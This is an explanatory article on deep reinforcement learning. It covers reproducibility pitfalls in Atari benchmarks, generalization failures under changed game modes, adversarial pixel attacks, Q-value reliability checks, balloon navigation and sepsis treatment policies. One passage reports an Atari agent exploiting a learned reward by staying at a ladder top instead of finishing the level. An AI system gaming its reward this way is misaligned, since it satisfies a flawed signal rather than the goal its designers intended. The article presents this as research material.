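Results also depend on hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or network size. In tests by Henderson and colleagues, the policy-gradient method PPO averaged a return of 2,790 on Hopper when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units.

Good settings for value-based agents do not always carry over from one game to another. In the 2026 tests of controlled bootstrapping, for example, the best replay ratio differed among the four Atari games. The amount of data also matters. Rainbow uses three-step returns when it trains for 200 million frames, while Agarwal and colleagues used ten-step returns for DER, which learns from only 100,000 steps.

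Settings also depend on one another. DDQL updates half as often as the tuned Double DQN, so it copies its target network every 60,000 steps instead of every 30,000, which keeps 7,500 updates between copies.

Researchers who tune an agent separately for each game can mistake luck for improvement. The published scores for an agent called SUNRISE came from the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. To measure the effect of this selection alone, Agarwal and colleagues gave another agent, DER, a setting that had no effect and picked its best result in the same way. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's advantage over DER.

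Published descriptions often leave out details that affect the result. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* lists several that the 2015 DQN paper omitted or barely mentioned. The original program plays 50,000 random steps before its first update, so that the network does not overfit to its earliest experience. The program then makes one update every four steps, although the paper's pseudocode suggests one per step.

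Treating a lost life as the end of the game was also essential for matching the published scores. On Breakout, an agent without this rule learned more slowly and caught up about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. On Seaquest, it did worse throughout.

The program's optimizer also differed from the RMSProp cited in the 2015 paper. RMSProp divides each weight's update by the square root of its average squared gradient, but the program subtracted the square of the average gradient before taking the root. When a weight's gradients mostly point in the same direction, this makes the divisor smaller and the step larger. If the average gradient is 0.9 and the average squared gradient is 1, the steps are more than twice as large. To get similar results with standard RMSProp, the new implementation had to cut the learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.00005.

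## Do trained agents stay reliable when conditions change?

Most of the scores so far come from agents that trained and played on the same version of a game. DQN's median score fell by half when games began from positions that human experts had reached. Researchers have since changed the colors, layouts or rules of games without training the networks further, and DQN's scores often collapse in these tests. Scores also often collapse for agents that never take a maximum over Q-values, so overestimation cannot be the whole explanation.

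### Other modes of the same game

Many Atari cartridges came with several modes, which vary the speed, the number of enemies or what the player can see. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames and then tested it on other modes. For comparison, they trained new agents directly on those modes. The scores are averages over five runs:

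| Game | What the mode changes | DQN in the default mode | Same agent in the new mode | New agent trained on the new mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway | More and faster traffic, with buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero | Play starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout | Bricks are invisible until the ball hits them | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
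| Space Invaders | The shields move from side to side | 699 | 259 | 754 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. In the mode with heavier traffic, the trained agent scored 0.2, while an agent that ignored the screen and repeated the single best action throughout the game would have scored 5.0.

The Freeway results point to overfitting. As training on the default mode continued, the agent's scores in the two modes with heavier traffic first rose and then fell, while its default score stayed high. Farebrother and colleagues added dropout and a penalty on large weights, two standard remedies for overfitting. With these remedies, the scores in those modes rose through most of training and reached 5.8 instead of 0.2 with the heavier traffic. The remedies also helped with the moving shields in Space Invaders (456 points instead of 259) but not in Breakout (31 instead of 43).

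The Hero result is simpler to explain because the agent usually got no further than level 3 or 4 in the default mode, so it had never seen level 5. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates tests on new levels, which keep the rules, from tests on new modes, which may change the objectives, opponents or rules. The Hero test is closer to a test on new levels, and narrow training data caused the result.

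The networks had still learned something useful. When the agents with dropout and the weight penalty trained for another 50 million frames on the Space Invaders mode with moving shields, they reached 1,034 points. A new agent reached 980 after 100 million frames on that mode alone.

### Easier games, lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) concentrated on changes that make a game easier or should not matter, because a lower score in a harder game is not surprising. Their software, HackAtari, alters the console's memory while the game runs and can freeze an opponent, remove enemies or recolor objects.

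To check that the changes were harmless, researchers recruited about 130 people, each of whom practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a changed version. Players did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze.

The agents had trained for 200 million frames. The table shows their scores before and after some of the changes. PPO and IMPALA are policy-gradient methods, and IMPALA also has a more complex network.

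| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: the shields are 3 pixels further right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
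| Star Gunner: the flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

An agent can benefit from an easier game, as in Star Gunner, but this was rare. Even IMPALA, the most robust agent that learned from pixels, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study.

Maximization bias cannot explain the failures that all three agents share, because PPO and IMPALA do not compute their targets by taking the highest of several noisy estimates. Training instability is also a poor explanation, since the agents played the original games well.

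In Pong, the evidence suggests that agents rely on a misleading visual cue. The computer opponent moves up and down with the ball, so its paddle shows roughly where the ball is. Earlier experiments found that agents relied on the opponent's position to return the ball, and hiding the opponent or changing its behavior made them play worse. Nothing penalizes this shortcut during normal training.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen but also earns points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues report that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue, which made sense given the rewards. When the monkeys were removed, agents that had rarely needed to climb scored almost nothing.

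Space Invaders is different because the value-based agents' scores fell far more. Moving the shields by 3 pixels lowered the scores of DQN and two of its variants by between 68% and 89%, compared with 18% for PPO and 28% for IMPALA. Something in how value-based agents learn may make them more sensitive to such a shift, but the test does not show what it is.

### What the agents rely on

One candidate is experience replay. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used the same network design to train DQN, a variant called QR-DQN and two policy-gradient agents, A2C and PPO, on Breakout. They estimated how much each object on the screen contributed to the network's output.

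Early in training, all the agents shifted their attention from the bricks to the ball and paddle. DQN and QR-DQN later shifted it back, until the bricks received about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Changing the color of the bricks eliminated nearly all of DQN's and QR-DQN's scores but did not lower those of A2C and PPO. Changing the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Beylier and colleagues traced the attention to bricks partly to the replay memory.

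Changing the bricks does not always hurt DQN. In the HackAtari tests, turning all the bricks red raised its score from 123 to 144, although another variant's score fell from 259 to 103. DQN discards color, so a new color affects it only through brightness, which the two studies may have changed by different amounts.

The input format also matters. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents with the same learning method (PPO) but gave them different inputs. One agent received pixels. Others received a list of objects with their positions, measured either from a corner of the screen or from the player's character. If the player is at (1, 0) and a target is at (1, 5), the target's relative position is (0, 5). This stays the same if both move by the same amount, so an agent that receives relative positions does not have to relearn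 the same response for every part of the screen.

Derstroff and colleagues shifted the whole picture slightly, without cutting off any of the game. They also tested the agents on HackAtari variants. The table shows how much of its performance each agent lost:

| Input to the agent | Shifted picture | HackAtari variants |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Screen positions, transformer | 50% | 30% |
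| Screen positions, simple network | 44% | 62% |
| Relative positions, transformer | about 1% | 4% |
| Relative positions, simple network | 5% | 7% |

The algorithm and reward were unchanged, so the difference in results between screen positions and relative positions must come from the representation. The agents given relative positions had help that a real system would lack, because the software read exact object positions from the console's memory and people chose the reference object for each game. The pixel agent's small loss on the variants may not contradict the 2025 collapses, because the variant tests used different games and changes and averaged the results with the interquartile mean, which drops the worst quarter.

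In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can change the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games performed worse under most changes, including simplifications and new images for the same objects. This makes it unlikely that the earlier collapses were a side effect of altering the console's memory. Delfosse and colleagues caution that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, so a lower score does not always mean the agent had learned a shortcut. Their software can also train agents on many variants at once, which would directly address the problem of narrow training data.

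Even unintended differences between two robots can make a trained agent perform worse. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that watches an Atari screen through a camera and moves a real joystick. Its agent was value-based, with a replay memory, a target network and 12-step returns. After six hours of learning on one robot, the agent played six games on that robot and on a second one of identical construction, and it did worse on the second in all six. In Pong, it moved the paddle toward the ball but kept narrowly missing.

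The agent failed in Pong because small physical differences between the robots upset its timing. When the agent continued to learn on the second robot in two of the games, its performance improved. Continued learning is a practical remedy where mistakes do little harm, as in a video game.

### Changes too small to see

An attacker can also make the network choose a bad action by computing pixel changes that, unlike the variants above, are too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that these attacks caused large drops in Atari scores for every learning method they tested. Policy-gradient agents were generally less vulnerable than DQN but still affected, so this is a weakness of neural networks in general rather than of Q-learning.

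Later training methods made DQN less vulnerable to small changes in its input images. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) added a penalty to DQN's loss when a small change to the image could alter the preferred action. On four Atari games, agents trained this way kept nearly their full scores under attacks that sharply lowered ordinary DQN's scores. The protection covers changes up to the size used in training. Shifting the whole picture changes many pixels by far more, so these agents may still fail when the screen shifts.

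### Can a Q-value serve as a warning?

A Q-value does not measure an agent's confidence, so it may not drop when the agent is about to fail. A value of 12 may be based on experience with thousands of similar screens or with none.

Overestimation makes high predicted values even harder to interpret. Suppose an agent typically predicts a return of 12 in familiar situations and collects 7. If it also predicts 12 on a screen unlike any in its training and collects nothing, the two situations can't be distinguished by the predicted value alone. Double DQN reduces the overestimation but does not remove it.

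Large errors in Q-values do not always lead to bad decisions. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) tested four methods on tasks whose rewards and transition probabilities differed from those in training. The method with the least accurate Q-values had the second-best policy, because the best action often still had the highest Q-value despite the errors. A check based only on the size of the error would have flagged an agent that was choosing well.

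Accurate values can also mislead if the reward is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which Atari agents trained on a learned reward function. In Montezuma's Revenge, this function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed there and never finished the level. A high Q-value in that position could correctly predict the learned reward even though the game score was not increasing. Better value estimates would not have fixed this, because the cause was a poorly chosen reward.

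One check compares the agent's predicted return with the discounted rewards it then receives. With γ = 0.99, the rewards of the next 300 steps carry 95% of the total weight, so 20 seconds of Atari play at 15 decisions a second is enough for an approximate test. Some overestimation is normal, so the sign of trouble is a gap larger than the agent's usual one. The check works only if the agent still receives rewards after training, and it detects a failure only after the agent has acted.

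Another check is to train several value networks and measure how much they disagree. The networks tend to agree on familiar states, where they have learned from similar data, but their estimates can differ on unfamiliar ones. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) found in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this disagreement reliably identified unfamiliar situations in their tests, but an uncertainty estimate based on dropout did not. However, networks trained on the same replay memory can learn the same shortcut and may then agree on a wrong value.

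### Balloons in the stratosphere

Value-based agents trained in simulation can work outside the simulator. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for the balloons that Loon used to provide internet access from the stratosphere. The balloons had no engine to push them sideways, so the controller had to keep each one within 50 kilometers of a ground station by moving it up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction.

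The controller used QR-DQN, which predicts a distribution of returns, and chose among rising, sinking and staying at the same height. In a 39-day test over the Pacific Ocean, it kept the balloons in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's previous controller.

To broaden the training data, the simulator added random variation to historical wind records, so the agent trained on many more wind patterns than the records contained. The network also received an estimate of how uncertain the wind was at each height, because forecasts are often wrong and a balloon measures the wind only where it is. The flights are good evidence that the controller could cope with real winds, but they do not show that its value estimates were accurate, because success was measured by time in range.

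### Treatment policies for sepsis

Reliability is much harder to test in medicine. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a variant of Double DQN on past intensive-care records. Every four hours, the agent chose one of 25 dose combinations. The researchers estimated that its policy could reduce deaths in hospital by up to 3.6%, from a baseline of 13.7%.

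No patient was treated by this policy, so the estimate had to come from the records of patients whose doctors had made their own choices. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explained why such estimates are fragile in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. One standard method gives more weight to patients whose doctors made the same choices as the policy. Over three days there are 18 choices. If doctor and policy agreed half of the time, independently at each step, only about one patient in 262,000 would match throughout. The database covers fewer than 50,000 patients, so the result can depend on just a few of them.

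The estimate by Raghu and colleagues combined this kind of weighting with a model of the values. The model makes the estimate less erratic, but its errors can affect the result, especially for doses that doctors rarely gave to similar patients. Double DQN does not solve this, because both of its networks are trained on the same records and lack data on the same treatments.

Patient records can also mislead an agent trained on them, because they omit some of the signs that lead doctors to give sicker patients stronger treatment. If those patients die more often, the treatment can look harmful in the data even if it helped. Fixing instability and overestimation in Q-learning would not correct this error, because it comes from missing information.
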